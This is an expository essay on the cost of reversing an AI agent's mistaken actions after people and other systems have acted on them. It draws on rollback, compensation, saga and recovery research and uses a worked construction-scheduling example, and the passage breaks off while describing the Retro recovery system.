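# Undoing an AI agent's actions after people and other systems have relied on them

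## What it takes to undo an agent's action, and what loose coupling promises

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and uses software tools to do it, for example by editing files, updating databases, sending messages or placing orders. Agents make mistakes, so the people who run them need ways to reverse their actions. Software engineers have several methods, most of them older than language models, that work well inside the system where the agent acted. But people and systems elsewhere may already have relied on the action. A colleague may have read the agent's output and made plans, another agent may have bought something because of it, and an outside company may have started work. Undo cost is everything people spend to reverse an action and to put right what others decided because of it. Engineers who build software from independent parts have good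 reasons to expect undo cost to stay low, but it depends on how many decisions were based on the action and whether anyone can find them.

Suppose a building firm has an agent that keeps the delivery schedule for its sites. On Monday 1 June, the agent misreads a carrier's message and posts 8 June as the delivery date for the roof trusses, instead of 15 June. Someone notices on Thursday and could correct the entry in one minute, which costs $1 if office time costs $60 an hour. But by then the site manager has pulled a crew of four off another job for the 8th. A second agent, which buys materials, has ordered brackets for the same day, and a supplier that can see the schedule has started producing the roof panels. Moving the crew back will cost the firm $800, the bracket seller charges $100 to change the order, and the supplier wants $500 to store panels that will be ready a week early. The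 figures are illustrative, but the subject here is the difference between the $1 it costs to correct the entry and the $1,400 it costs to deal with what others did in reliance on it.

### Ways of taking an action back

Rollback returns a system to an earlier saved state. If the agent had overwritten a document, the firm could restore last night's copy. But this can also erase changes made since the copy was saved. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, applied an agent's edit to four test files, added a later edit to a separate paragraph, and compared ways of removing the first. Restoring the saved copy erased the later edit in all four files. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current one, removed the agent's edit and kept the later one. When both edits were on the same line, the merge changed nothing and left the conflict for a person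 to resolve. They found the same problem in a small database, where deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had added later. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a test that only compared before and after would have passed.

Compensation is a new action meant to offset an earlier one that can't be erased. *Enterprise Integration Patterns*, a reference work for engineers who connect business software, gives the example of a company that sends a letter in error, then phones the customer and asks them to ignore it. Similarly, reversing a bank transfer restores the balance but leaves both transfers on the statement. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for cloud developers, warns that compensation can itself fail and that cancelling a flight may not bring a full refund. Database theorists have also studied the limits of compensation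 formally.

An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. "Set the delivery date to 15 June" is idempotent, but "move the date back a week" is not. MDN's *Idempotent*, a page for web developers, contrasts a request to delete a record, which has no further effect when repeated, with a request to add a row, which adds another row each time. If a connection drops and the agent cannot tell whether its correction arrived, it can send the correction again if the operation is idempotent. For other operations, engineers attach a key that lets the server recognise a repeat. In *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how well agents recover from failures, the key comes from the task, the tool's name and its arguments, so identical calls carry the same key. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that after a restore, an agent may word its request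 slightly differently, and the server will then treat it as new.

### Reconcilers, event logs and dependency graphs

With declarative configuration, an operator writes down the state a system should be in and leaves the steps to software. A program called a reconciler compares the written state with the actual one and acts to close the gap. A thermostat works this way, and is the opening example in *Controllers*, a documentation page for Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines. If the firm kept its schedule like this, someone would correct one line in a file and the reconciler would change the posted date to match, as often as necessary. People sometimes change the live system directly because it is easier. The file and the system then diverge, which *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) calls drift.

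An event log stores every change in order, while an ordinary database keeps only the latest state. Martin Fowler's *Event Sourcing* (2005) gives the example of a ship-tracking program whose log records the ship King Roy's departure from San Francisco and its arrival in Hong Kong. If a past event turns out to be wrong, the program can reverse it and everything after it, insert the right event and replay the rest. Fowler notes that "add $10" is easy to reverse by subtraction, while "set the balance to $110" is reversible only if the log also kept the old balance. Choosing "add" because it is easier to reverse gives up idempotence, since only "set" is safe to repeat.

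A dependency graph shows which things need which others. Bazel, a tool that builds programs from their source files, creates its graph from what programmers declare each part needs. According to Bazel's *Review the dependency graph*, the graph lets the tool rebuild a program accurately after a change. Researchers have begun to make such graphs for agents. The method in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) starts from a stored memory found to be false and traces the agent's later claims and actions that may rest on it. It leaves alone those with independent support and reruns the affected ones that bear on the answer.

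### The argument that undo stays cheap

Loose technical coupling means that people can change or revert one part of a system without breaking the others. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, 2015) describes the traditional software engineering lesson that strong boundaries between parts make isolated changes easy. By that reasoning, loose coupling should keep undo cost additive, meaning that undoing several actions costs the sum of what each would have cost to reverse when the agent took it. Suppose that on Monday the agent also changed a phone number and renamed a folder, and that each of the three changes takes a minute to reverse. At $1 a minute, the sum is $3. Undo cost is superadditive when it exceeds that sum because people must also deal with later decisions built on the actions.

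The additive case is strong when its conditions hold. If each part has a declared state, a reconciler can reset the date without changing the phone number. If the reset is idempotent, a failure halfway through does no damage. If edits are separate, a merge removes the early one and keeps the later ones. One failure also does not have to undo a whole plan. In Microsoft's travel example, a customer who has booked three flights and cannot get a hotel room would usually prefer another hotel to cancelling the flights. If cancellation is necessary, some of the undo steps can run in parallel and in a different order from the original steps.

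Experiments with agents support part of this. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) define the burden of changing a plan as the sum of the compensating actions and the abandoned steps, under any additive measure. They had a language model carry out tasks such as planning an event with simulated tools, and changed the user's requirements partway through. An agent that went back only as far as the first conflicting action discarded an average of 0.78 finished steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again. A second model, acting as judge, rated the results 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Selective undo can therefore waste little work when everything that matters is in the agent's own list of steps, but the experiment didn't include other people, such as a site manager, who might have read the first plan.

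Many actions also need no undoing. Waghmare and Sufi catalogued 536 agent tools and rated 333 as changing nothing, but they rated 115 of the other 203 as irreversible. These are draft ratings, and when one of the two reviewed them with AI help, the review matched them only about half the time.

A defender of loose coupling can also argue that the people, agents and outside services that act on an agent's output will often correct themselves. A manager who looks at the schedule every morning sees 15 June on Friday and moves the crew back. A purchasing agent that rereads the date before confirming an order avoids buying for the wrong day. If a decision is still open and whoever is making it keeps checking, the correction reaches them through the same channel as the mistake, and nobody has to trace the mistake's effects. This is probably the best argument on the additive side, but it fails for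 the panels, which the supplier has already started to make, and for anyone who wrote the date down once and had no reason to look again.

### Dependencies that form through reading

Semantic coupling is a dependency that exists because a person or system read an output, took it to be true or settled, and acted on it. The crew's rota is wrong because the date was wrong, even though an engineer would consider the rota and the scheduling software entirely separate: the rota does not call the software and would survive its deletion. The coupling can form as soon as the output is released, meaning that it becomes visible to a downstream actor. It produces a dependent decision, which the actor would have made differently, or would need to check again, if the output had been different.

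People, other agents and outside services can each make an agent's action hard to undo. Jack Vanlightly's *Remediation*, an essay about two agents that destroyed users' data in 2025, points out that nobody can unread an e-mail, and that wrong findings can lead both people and software into wrong actions. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes an agent that fails after other agents have already used its data, so that their actions may no longer be valid. The *UndoBench* comparison left out restoring a saved checkpoint, because nobody can take a snapshot of someone else's cloud or payment service. *L3M* (2026), which presents software for running agents, has a separate category for effects where the software can restore the agent's own state but the outside world may already have seen the result. Waghmare and Sufi's definition of exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier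 state and the authority to write it back. It also requires that no outside party has seen, received or acted on the change.

A dependency is unrecorded when no dependency graph, reconciler or event log links a decision to the output it relied on. All three decisions in the example have unrecorded dependencies, though the reasons differ by tool.

A reconciler acts only on the objects under its control. In Kubernetes, labels mark which objects belong to which controller, and each controller leaves the rest alone. The firm's reconciler would change 8 June to 15 June, but it would not change the crew's rota or the supplier's production line. The rota is in the manager's calendar, and no file declares what it should be. The production line belongs to another company. The purchasing system may have its own reconciler, but its declared state is now "brackets on 8 June" because the second agent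 requested that date. That reconciler would therefore protect the mistaken order against accidental change.

An event log records changes to one application's state, so it has a line for the agent that set the date but none for the manager who only read the schedule. An access log would narrow the search by showing that the manager opened the page, but it wouldn't show that a crew moved as a result. The order for brackets is in the purchasing system's log, but nothing links it to the schedule entry, and the firm can't see the supplier's records. Replay can make matters worse because outside systems treat a replayed message like a new one, as Fowler warns in *Event Sourcing*. Replaying the purchasing system's week with the right date would send the seller a second order unless a filter blocked it. Mathias Verraes's *Eventsourcing Patterns* (2019) recommends that a system also store its own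 decisions as events. If the second agent did this and named the entry it had relied on, the firm could trace the brackets. The manager and the supplier would still be missing, because neither makes decisions inside the firm's software.

A dependency graph built from declarations misses any dependency that nobody declared. Bazel's documentation shows how this can cause failures even among programs. Part *a* uses part *c* without declaring it, which works because *a* declares *b* and *b* declares *c*. Then someone rewrites *b* so that it no longer needs *c*, and *a* breaks although nobody changed it. The graph in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* is built from the agent's own memory and actions rather than hand-written declarations. It could find a summary that the scheduling agent wrote from the wrong date. But the bracket order is in a different agent's history, and the manager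 and the supplier have no such history.

The nearest precedent is in machine learning, where Sculley and colleagues used the term "undeclared consumers" for programs that silently use a model's output as input. They warned that this hidden coupling can make the model much harder to change. Access restrictions can expose such programs, but it is harder to list the people who saw the output, such as a manager who glanced at a screen.

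### A formula for undo cost

The costs in the example fall under four heads, which give a formula for any action:

U = R + F + nC + mP

U is the undo cost, and R is the cost of reversing the action itself. F is the cost of finding the n decisions that may depend on the action. Testing whether one of these decisions still holds costs C on average, and repairing each of the m decisions that fail the test costs P on average.

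For the building firm, R is $1. An office worker spends 90 minutes asking around the site, going through the access log and ringing suppliers, so F is $90. The worker finds eight decisions that used the date, and each takes 15 minutes to check, so nC is $120. Five decisions are still sound. A safety inspection on 22 June, for instance, works with either date. The other three, about the crew, the brackets and the panels, need repairs that cost $1,400 in total.

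| Case | R | F | nC | mP | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $1 | $90 | $120 | $1,400 | $1,611 |
| All eight decisions turn out to hold | $1 | $90 | $120 | $0 | $211 |
| A complete record makes finding free | $1 | $0 | $120 | $1,400 | $1,521 |
| Correction comes before release | $1 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $1 |

The second row is easy to overlook, but the firm pays $210 to investigate a mistake even when it turns out to have harmed nobody. The third row shows the limit of better records, which shorten the search but don't reduce the repairs. Staging, which holds back an output until someone has checked the work it belongs to, is meant to address the last row, but it takes time.

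The formula has weaknesses. F assumes that the search ends, but the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that the vast majority of the agent systems it covered have no bounded set of decisions to repair after a bad record. If the search misses the supplier, U is $515 too low and the panels are still a week early. Checks can also go out of date. If the carrier moves the trusses again, to 17 June, someone has to test all eight decisions against the new date.

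By the definition above, the wrong date has a superadditive undo cost, because reversing it on Monday morning would have cost $1. Undoing two such mistakes can still cost less than twice as much as undoing one. If the agent had also posted a wrong delivery date for the windows, a single call to the manager might settle both, and undoing the pair could cost well under $3,222, though still far more than $2.

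Compounding also requires decisions that rest on other dependent decisions. The crew left another job, whose client may have put off a tenant, who may then have extended a lease. If each decision leads to an average of b more, the original eight grow to a total of 8(1 + b + b² + …). That total never exceeds 16 if b is one half, but if b is two, it reaches 56 in three generations, counting the original eight as the first. Checking those 56 decisions costs $840, before any repairs.

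## What the theory of rollback says about effects that others have acted on

Since the 1970s, computer scientists have studied how a program can return to an earlier state after other programs have used its results. Most of this work concerns machines that crash and bank transfers that fail halfway, not agents that misread a carrier's message. It still applies to agents because it gives the exact, narrow conditions under which people can undo one thing and leave everything else alone.

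### Output commit

Suppose several programs work together by sending one another messages. Each saves a copy of its state from time to time and restarts from the last copy after a crash. If program A restarts from a point before it sent a message to program B, then B holds a message that A has no record of sending. B has to go back too, and so does any program that B has sent a message to since. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues describe in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* how this can continue until every program is back at the beginning and all the work is lost, which is known as the domino effect. Programs can prevent it by coordinating when they save, or by logging messages so that they can replay them.

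These remedies work only for participants that can return to an earlier state. A printer can't take back a character, and a cash machine can't recover the notes it has paid out. Before releasing any output, the system must therefore make certain that it could recover the state that produced it after any later failure. This is called the output commit problem. Solving it delays each output until the system has saved enough information to recover that state.

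Lowell, Chandra and Chen (2000) showed in *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery* that a program can recover from a crash without contradicting its earlier output if it saves the result of every unpredictable event, such as a coin flip or a keystroke, before it shows or saves anything that depends on that result. For example, suppose a program flips a coin, prints "heads" and crashes before saving the result. When it restarts, it may flip again and print "tails", although no correct run could print both. Several real applications could save results this way with an overhead of 0–12%, provided that the failures simply stopped the program.

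Output commit protects against losing a state, but the agent that posted the wrong date, 8 June, lost nothing. A perfect solution to the output commit problem would restore that wrong date after a power cut. Lowell and colleagues found that bugs that corrupt a program's state are hard to recover from, even when they assumed that the program would detect its own fault and stop before showing anything incorrect. The program has to save its work before each output, but it also has to discard enough work to return to a point before the bug. For more than 90% of application faults, programs broke one of these requirements by meeting the other.

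### Dirty reads and cascading aborts

Database designers have the same problem on a smaller scale. A transaction is a group of operations that should take effect together or not at all. It either commits, which makes its results permanent, or aborts, in which case the database removes them. A dirty read happens when one transaction reads a value that another has written but not yet committed.

*Transactional Information Systems* (Weikum and Vossen, 2002) illustrates the problem of acting on a change that is later undone with two programs, one that adds 100 to a number and one that subtracts 100. Suppose the number is a bank balance of $20. The first program records a deposit, raising the balance to $120. The second reads $120, approves a withdrawal of $100 and calculates a new balance of $20. Then the deposit fails and the database restores the original $20, after which the second program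 writes its own $20. The customer has withdrawn $100 from an account that never properly held more than $20, and the balance is still $20.

To fix this, the database must abort the withdrawal as well as the deposit, then anything that relied on the withdrawal, and so on. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, warn that the number of these cascading aborts can become uncontrollable. Textbooks offer two rules for limiting them. Under the weaker rule, a transaction may read uncommitted data but may not commit until the transaction that wrote the data has committed. Cascades can still happen, but only among uncommitted transactions. Under the stricter rule, a transaction may read only committed data, which prevents cascades.

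Both rules provide safety by making someone wait. That is reasonable for a transfer that takes a fraction of a second, but much less so for a delivery schedule that a site manager needs all week. Neither rule helps with a transaction that commits normally and later turns out to have been a mistake. Korth and colleagues call such a transaction "committed erroneously", since it was valid under the system's rules and the reasons for undoing it came from outside. The wrong delivery date is a mistake of this kind.

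Within software, cascades can work well. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, added dependency tracking to a system in which language-model agents share a memory. In 120 sessions of the live test, supervisors retracted a plan that other work depended on. In all of them, tracking prevented work built on the withdrawn plan from surviving, while the untracked version left corrupted results. But Khan points out that cascading aborts assume every effect can be undone, which stops being true once an agent has sent an e-mail or made a payment.

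### Sagas

Waiting causes the most delay when transactions are long, because they hold on to data that many short ones need. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, and letting other transactions run in between. The database guarantees that either every step succeeds or compensating transactions run to amend the completed steps. Each step's results become visible as soon as that step commits, possibly long before the saga ends. A saga therefore gains speed by giving up the protection against early reading.

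*Recovery within Long Running Transactions* (Colombo and Pace, 2011) uses an online bookshop as an example. The shop takes books out of stock, packs them while charging the customer, and then arranges a courier. If it can't get a courier, it refunds the customer and unpacks the books, then returns them to stock and sends an e-mail. The shop generally undoes its steps in reverse order, because it shouldn't raise the stock count if nobody managed to unpack the books. The shop controls all of these steps, but once it has placed an order with an outside shipping agent, it can't restore the agent's earlier state. It can only ask whether there is still time to cancel. If there isn't, the compensation is an apology to the customer.

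### What a compensation has to achieve

Korth and colleagues wanted to undo a transaction whose results other transactions had already read, without undoing those other transactions. They set three requirements. If no other transaction has read the data, compensation must have the same effect as a plain undo. Other transactions may see the data as it was before or after the compensation, but never partway through. Finally, compensation must preserve any condition that the dependent transactions have together made true, such as every passenger having a seat, provided that the condition also held at the start and that undoing the original transaction doesn't itself conflict with it.

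These requirements leave a lot open, so the paper also defines an ideal called soundness. A compensation is sound if it leaves the database in a state that the dependent transactions could have produced had the original transaction never happened. The paper proves that this holds when every operation in the dependent transactions commutes with every operation in the compensation, meaning that their order doesn't affect the result. For example, if one transaction adds 2 to a total, another adds 7, and a compensation subtracts the 2, the total is the same as if only the 7 had been added.

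In the airline example that Korth and colleagues give, the compensation isn't sound. A flight has 100 seats, of which 95 are taken, and the airline has refused ten requests. A customer books the last five seats. Another then asks for three, and the airline refuses. When the first customer cancels, the records show 95 seats taken and eleven refusals. If the first customer had never booked, they would show 98 seats taken and ten refusals. Korth and colleagues still consider the outcome of the cancellation acceptable, and as bookkeeping it is, but three people who could have flown were turned away and the airline has lost three fares.

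The difference comes from how the second request used the seat count. In the paper's model, a program copies a value into its own working memory before using it to decide anything, and this copying does not commute with a later change to the value. A transaction that only added three to the count would have been safe, but one that read the count and chose what to do was not. A program that only updates the same schedule differs in the same way from a manager who reads a date and sends a crew somewhere.

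Korth and colleagues then relaxed soundness, requiring only that the final state keep certain desirable properties. They proved three theorems about this weaker goal, but two of them exclude any dependent program that branches, doing different things depending on what it has read. They concede that many transactions in practical systems meet none of their criteria, and recommend releasing uncommitted data only to transactions that meet them. For the rest, what to undo is a matter of policy. When a customer returns goods, the shop may already have reordered them from its supplier and added the customer to a mailing list, and the theory doesn't determine whether the shop should cancel the order or delete the name. The theory also doesn't cover actions such as dispensing cash, which they left out for simplicity.

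### Effect histories

The database theory describes reads and writes in one store. An agent mostly acts through tools that belong to other people, so neither it nor its software can always tell what happened. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, therefore model an "effect history", which records events in the world separately from what the agent's software knows about them. For example, the software may list a payment as confirmed, failed or unknown, whether or not it went through. The history also records dependencies, written dep(x ← e), which means that someone produced effect x after observing effect e. An effect survives if it occurred and no compensation neutralised it.

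In this model, a workflow is a set of tool calls that serve one goal. It is safe if the effects that survive are consistent with how it ended, so a workflow can be unsafe even when every step succeeds. In one example, an agent with a €1,500 budget books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget, so the agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel. The flight is non-refundable and stays booked, which is inconsistent with an abandoned trip.

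Trofimov and Novikov list eight such anomalies. Some come from not knowing whether an effect occurred, as when an agent pays an invoice twice because the first confirmation went missing. Two, which they number A6 and A8, are about reliance.

In A6, or contaminated speculation, an agent pursues two branches of a plan at once. The first branch reserves a meeting room, and the second sends invitations that name the room. The agent then chooses the second branch and cancels the first, including the reservation, so the invitations name a room that is no longer reserved. Trofimov and Novikov compare this to a dirty read, except that the second branch relies on an effect in the world instead of a value in a database. They note that the problem would arise even if the agent could recall the invitations, because it comes from the second branch's dependence on the first. The remedy is to track that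 dependency and let the second branch commit only when the reservation is certain to stand.

In A8, or phantom compensation, an agent sends an offer to a supplier, who acts on it, perhaps by buying materials. The agent then successfully withdraws the offer. In the model's terms, the offer e has been neutralised, but the supplier's action x, which depends on it (dep(x ← e)), survives. The agent's own records may look normal.

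The two cases differ in who produced the surviving effect. The agent's software sent the invitations, so it could have recorded that they depended on the room. The supplier's action did not come from any call by that software, and none of the software's compensations applies to it. In the building firm from the previous section, the roof panels are a clear case of A8. The bracket order is closer to A6 if one system manages both of the firm's agents, and to A8 if each runs separately. The crew's move is also A8, even though the manager is on the firm's payroll, because a person made the decision outside the software.

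Trofimov and Novikov conclude from this that compensation is limited. Once an outside actor has observed a released effect and reacted to it, retracting the effect does not undo the reaction. This is the third of their four limits on what software can guarantee when it can only call tools from outside. The only general protection is to control who can see an effect and when. They present the four limits as consequences of their definitions and leave formal proofs to future work.

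The limit is close to true by definition, since the model starts by assuming that the software can't compensate for outsiders' reactions. This makes the limit hard to dispute but also restricts how much it establishes. People may still be able to repair the harm. The building firm can ring the panel supplier and pay $500 for storage, provided the supplier agrees and someone knows there is a supplier to ring. The limit doesn't cover how often outsiders react or what their reactions cost, and Trofimov and Novikov list a cost model as future work.

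Prevention isn't always possible either. An agent that negotiates for someone can't learn how the other side will respond without making an offer. One study compared six agent systems and found that none controls outside reactions. It also surveyed the standard labels on agents' tools and found no field for such control.

### When undo cost stays additive

These results can be combined with the formula in the previous section, U = R + F + nC + mP. Suppose someone undoes k actions, and that reversing each one still costs what it would have cost when the agent took it. Then

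U = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) + F + nC + mP

where F, n and m now cover all the actions together. The sum in brackets is the additive undo cost. None of the other terms can be negative, so the total is additive only if the costs of finding, checking and repairing dependent decisions are all zero.

That can happen when nobody relied on the output, which is the case in which Korth and colleagues reduce compensation to plain undo. Recent agent designs depend on similar conditions. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) guarantees recovery only for effects in places that the system alone can modify and that it can restore. It also assumes that different components have independent effects. The system may hold back any other effect or compensate for it.

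The theory by Zhai and colleagues also arrives at additive costs, but by a different route. It assigns each conflicting action a cost according to its type: nothing for an action that changed nothing, usually a little for one with an exact inverse, and more for one that needs compensation. If an action is irreversible, the revised request can't be fully met. Creating a file can be exactly reversed by deleting it, and the theory assigns that deletion the same cost whether nobody has read the file or a thousand people have. The theory also treats an agent's beliefs as always reversible, because the software can cut the later part of the agent's context, the text the model works from. The beliefs of a manager who has read the schedule can't be removed this way. The theory's results are sound for the costs it counts, but it leaves out the costs that arise when others rely on an action's effects.

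No repair is needed either when people relied on the output but all their decisions still hold. Colombo and Pace give an example with two transfers, one of €100 into account A and one of €90 from A to account B. If the first fails, the second may have to fail too, but only if A didn't have enough money without the €100. If A began with €200, removing the €100 leaves €110 after the second transfer, and nobody needs to do anything. If A began with €50, the reliance is the same, but A has too little slack and ends up €40 overdrawn.

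Neither condition is strictly sufficient, because someone also has to know that it holds. Otherwise the building firm still pays its $210 for searching and checking. The firm can skip that work if it knows the output was never released, since there is then nothing to find. Slack can also make the search unnecessary if someone has recorded it. For example, a bank that knows account A has held at least €500 all week need not examine a €90 transfer. But the site manager probably never wrote down how late the trusses could be before the crew's plans had to change.

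### Growth and compounding

An undo cost can be superadditive without compounding. In the building firm's case, checking and repairing eight decisions cost $1,520, or $190 each on average. If 80 people had made similar decisions independently, the bill would be around $15,200, plus the cost of a longer search. That is far more than the $1 it takes to correct the entry, but each additional reader adds about the same amount. The total grows in line with the number of dependent decisions, as long as they do not affect one another and there is a ceiling on what each costs to repair. A firm can budget for such a cost, or limit it by limiting the number of readers.

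Correcting the wrong truss and window dates together saves more when more decisions relied on both. Suppose eight decisions relied on the truss date and six on the window date, with four relying on both. Correcting the dates on different days would take two searches at $90 and 14 checks at $15, or $390. Correcting them together would take one search and ten checks, or $240. Repairs may overlap in the same way. The cost is still superadditive, but it is lower than the cost of two separate late corrections, so whether a study finds a saving depends on which comparison it uses.

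Costs can grow faster than the number of dependent decisions if the repairs interfere with one another. Suppose the site has one dry store, which can hold the panels or the brackets but not both. If both arrive early, the firm has to rent a container. Among n repairs there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might conflict. If every pair added $50, three repairs would cost an extra $150 and thirty would cost $21,750. Most pairs probably don't conflict, so this is a high estimate. In the extreme case, no repair may be possible. Trofimov and Novikov argue that when two effects are irreversible and their order matters, software has no general way to reach the state that the proper order would have produced.

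Consequences can also compound through chains of decisions, in which each decision prompts an average of b more. The table uses illustrative figures to show the running total of further decisions after each round, starting from a single decision.

| Rounds completed | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 3 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 4 | 12.2 |
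| 5 | 0.97 | 5 | 19.8 |

At b = 0.5 the total never exceeds one, however long the process runs. At b = 1.5 it is about 19.8 after five rounds and 170 after ten. If a round takes two working days, then finding a mistake after four weeks instead of two means checking more than eight times as many decisions. If readers instead arrived at a steady rate and prompted nothing further, the same delay would only double the number. Delay therefore adds much more checking when b is above one, and almost none when b is well below it.

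The calculation assumes that b stays the same in every round and that no two chains lead to the same decision, and either assumption can make the total too high. The client whose crew left may have relied heavily on the firm's plans, but the client's tenant may have wanted a longer lease anyway. *A Branching Random Walk with a Barrier* (Biggins, Lubachevsky and colleagues, 1991) studies this kind of fading in general terms. It assumes that a child is likely to be weaker than its parent and that a child who is too weak will have no children, and it examines when the family survives. As a simple version, if b starts at 1.5 and falls by a fifth each round, five rounds produce about 7.2 further decisions instead of 19.8, and the chain soon dies out. The number of people who could react also limits the total.

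Similar mathematics applies to real rollback software. Some programs that run simulations on many processors let each processor work ahead and roll back if a late message contradicts what it has done. *An Analysis of Rollback-Based Simulation* (Lubachevsky, Shwartz and Weiss, 1991) found that this method can abruptly become unstable. Its analysis suggests that a method that is efficient in a small system may be inefficient in a large one, or may run quickly for a while and then suddenly slow down. So if an agent's actions were easy to undo in small trials, that is only weak evidence that they will be easy to undo in larger deployments. But the paper also presents a version that filters rollbacks, and proves that it stays efficient under suitable assumptions, so the instability is not inevitable.

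The recovery procedure can itself cause repeated rollbacks. Smith and Johnson (1996), in *Minimizing Timestamp Size for Completely Asynchronous Optimistic Recovery with Minimal Rollback*, describe an earlier method in which one program's failure could, in the worst case, make another roll back an exponential number of times. They trace this to programs that did not roll back as soon as they could have known that their state was invalid. In their own method, every message carries a compact record of what it depends on, and a single failure makes any other program roll back at most once. They also prove that no method with the same properties can guarantee a lower maximum size for these records, and that maximum grows with the number of programs and failures. Tracking can thus prevent repeated rollbacks provided that every dependency travels in a message that software can label, but the manager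 who read 8 June on a screen and then phoned the crew passed on no such record.

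## Recovery systems that tried to trace dependents: an e-mail server and linked web services

Between 2003 and 2013, researchers at Berkeley and MIT built four systems that undo a past mistake or attack and then deal with its consequences. They cover a mail server, a single computer, a web application and a group of independent web services. All four record more than an ordinary event log does, and some record what people read. They are therefore a good test of how much work better records can save in finding, checking and repairing dependent decisions.

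### Rewind, repair and replay

*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes a recovery system for people who run mail servers, whose mistakes can lose other people's e-mail. Suppose an operator installs an upgrade at nine on Monday that garbles some incoming messages, and nobody notices until eleven. Restoring the previous night's backup would remove the upgrade, but it would also lose the mail that had arrived since and reverse users' filing and deletions. The system keeps the new mail and the users' changes by recovering in three steps.

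The operator first rewinds the whole machine, including its operating system, to a saved copy from before nine. Because this replaces everything, the operator doesn't have to work out what the upgrade damaged. The operator then makes the repair, which can be any change, from removing the upgrade to installing different mail software. Finally, the system replays on the repaired machine what users and outside senders did after nine.

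For replay to work, the log has to contain what people asked for, not what the faulty software did in response. A proxy, a program placed between the users and the mail server, records each request as one of 13 "verbs", for actions such as delivering a message, reading it, copying it or creating a folder. When a user deletes a message, the proxy records an instruction to delete that particular message, not a change to a file on disk. Mail software often identifies a message by its position in a folder, which a repair may alter, so the system also gives every message a permanent identifier.

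Replay often produces different results from the original run, since that is the purpose of the repair. A difference needs attention only if someone saw the earlier result. The system therefore stores a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, of what each user saw, and compares it with what the same request returns during replay. Messages or folders that have changed or disappeared count as inconsistencies. New messages and changes of order don't, because most mail programs sort messages anyway. When the system finds an inconsistency, it usually puts a message in the user's mailbox that apologises, describes the change and explains why it was necessary. Unlike systems that follow the output commit rule, this one can roll back past an output it has already released.

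### Deletions that depended on what a message said

Suppose a user called Maria opened one of the garbled messages at 9:20 and deleted it. During replay the message is readable and turns out to be a customer's order. If the system repeats her deletion, the recovered order will immediately be lost again. The log records that she read the message before deleting it, which is more than most event logs would record, but it doesn't include her reason. She may have deleted the message because it was garbled, or she may delete everything from that sender.

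Brown and Patterson solve this with a rule they call squashing. When replay changes something that a user has seen, the system finds the later verbs that do not commute with the original reading, a test much like the one in Korth and colleagues' theory of compensation. If one of these verbs destroys or overwrites something, the system typically cancels it, tells the user and lets the user decide again. Other verbs go ahead. Maria would get the order back with an explanation, and could delete it again.

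To avoid losing data, the rule sometimes restores messages that nobody wants. A hash shows that the text has changed, but not whether the change would have mattered to the reader. The rule can also miss real dependencies. Suppose Maria read in her inbox that a project had been cancelled, and emptied the project's folder. Under the paper's rules, reading a message in one folder commutes with emptying another, so replay would empty the project's folder again even if the repair had removed the message about the cancellation.

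If she had instead phoned a contractor to call off the work, the system would have had no verb to squash. The 13 verbs also don't cover e-mail that a user sends to another server. Brown and Patterson write that they don't intend to tackle the problem of unsending e-mail on the Internet.

### Failures that someone has already heard about

People also make decisions because something failed. If a user tries to create a folder with an illegal name, the server refuses immediately and the user picks another name. A later repair might make the first name legal, but creating that folder during replay would be pointless because the user already has another. The system therefore never replays a request if the user learned immediately that it had failed.

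The operator has more time to fix a failed delivery, because the sender isn't waiting for an answer. A badly configured server may reject valid mail and send the sender a bounce message. Brown and Patterson's system delays the final bounce, typically for four hours. If the operator corrects the settings within that time, replay can deliver the message and the sender needs to do nothing. After the final bounce goes out, the system does not deliver the message in any later replay, because it has no record of how the sender reacted. The sender may have tried another address, asked someone else or given up.

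The four-hour window is a simple case of staging an action and then making it final. If the operator notices the mistake after five hours, the recipient will not get the message, even though the system could deliver it. The window also doesn't prevent all reliance. People who mistype an address are used to hearing about it quickly, so the system immediately sends a provisional notice that delivery has failed and that it will keep trying. A sender in a hurry could act on that notice within minutes.

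Brown and Patterson tested the system with a standard benchmark that simulated half an hour of peak traffic from 10,000 users. Undo support added 484 milliseconds to the median mail-retrieval session and 141 milliseconds to the median delivery session. Excluding junk data written by a bug, they estimated that the log would grow by 0.45 GB a day for every 1,000 users, so a 120 GB disk could hold three and a half weeks of records for all 10,000. Rewinding took just under ten minutes, and replay ran 1.3 times as fast as the original traffic, so undoing and replaying the half hour would take about 33 minutes. During that time, new deliveries would wait, and users could look at their mail but not change anything.

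This overhead is modest, but the simulated users did not act on what messages said, so the test couldn't measure how often squashing would rescue a message like Maria's or restore junk. Brown and Patterson say a true evaluation would need human participants, and left that for later work.

### Rerunning only what changed

The mail system replays the whole log from the point of the mistake. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) presented Retro, which reduces this work by recording dependencies. Retro logs what each program on a Linux computer reads and writes. To undo an intruder's action, it restores the affected files and reruns only the later actions whose inputs have changed. For example, suppose an intruder adds an account to the password file, and then a legitimate user, Alice, logs in. The login program reads the file but uses only Alice's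 entry, which is the same with or without the intruder's account. Retro can confirm this by rerunning the small part of the program that looks up her entry, so it doesn't need to repeat her login.

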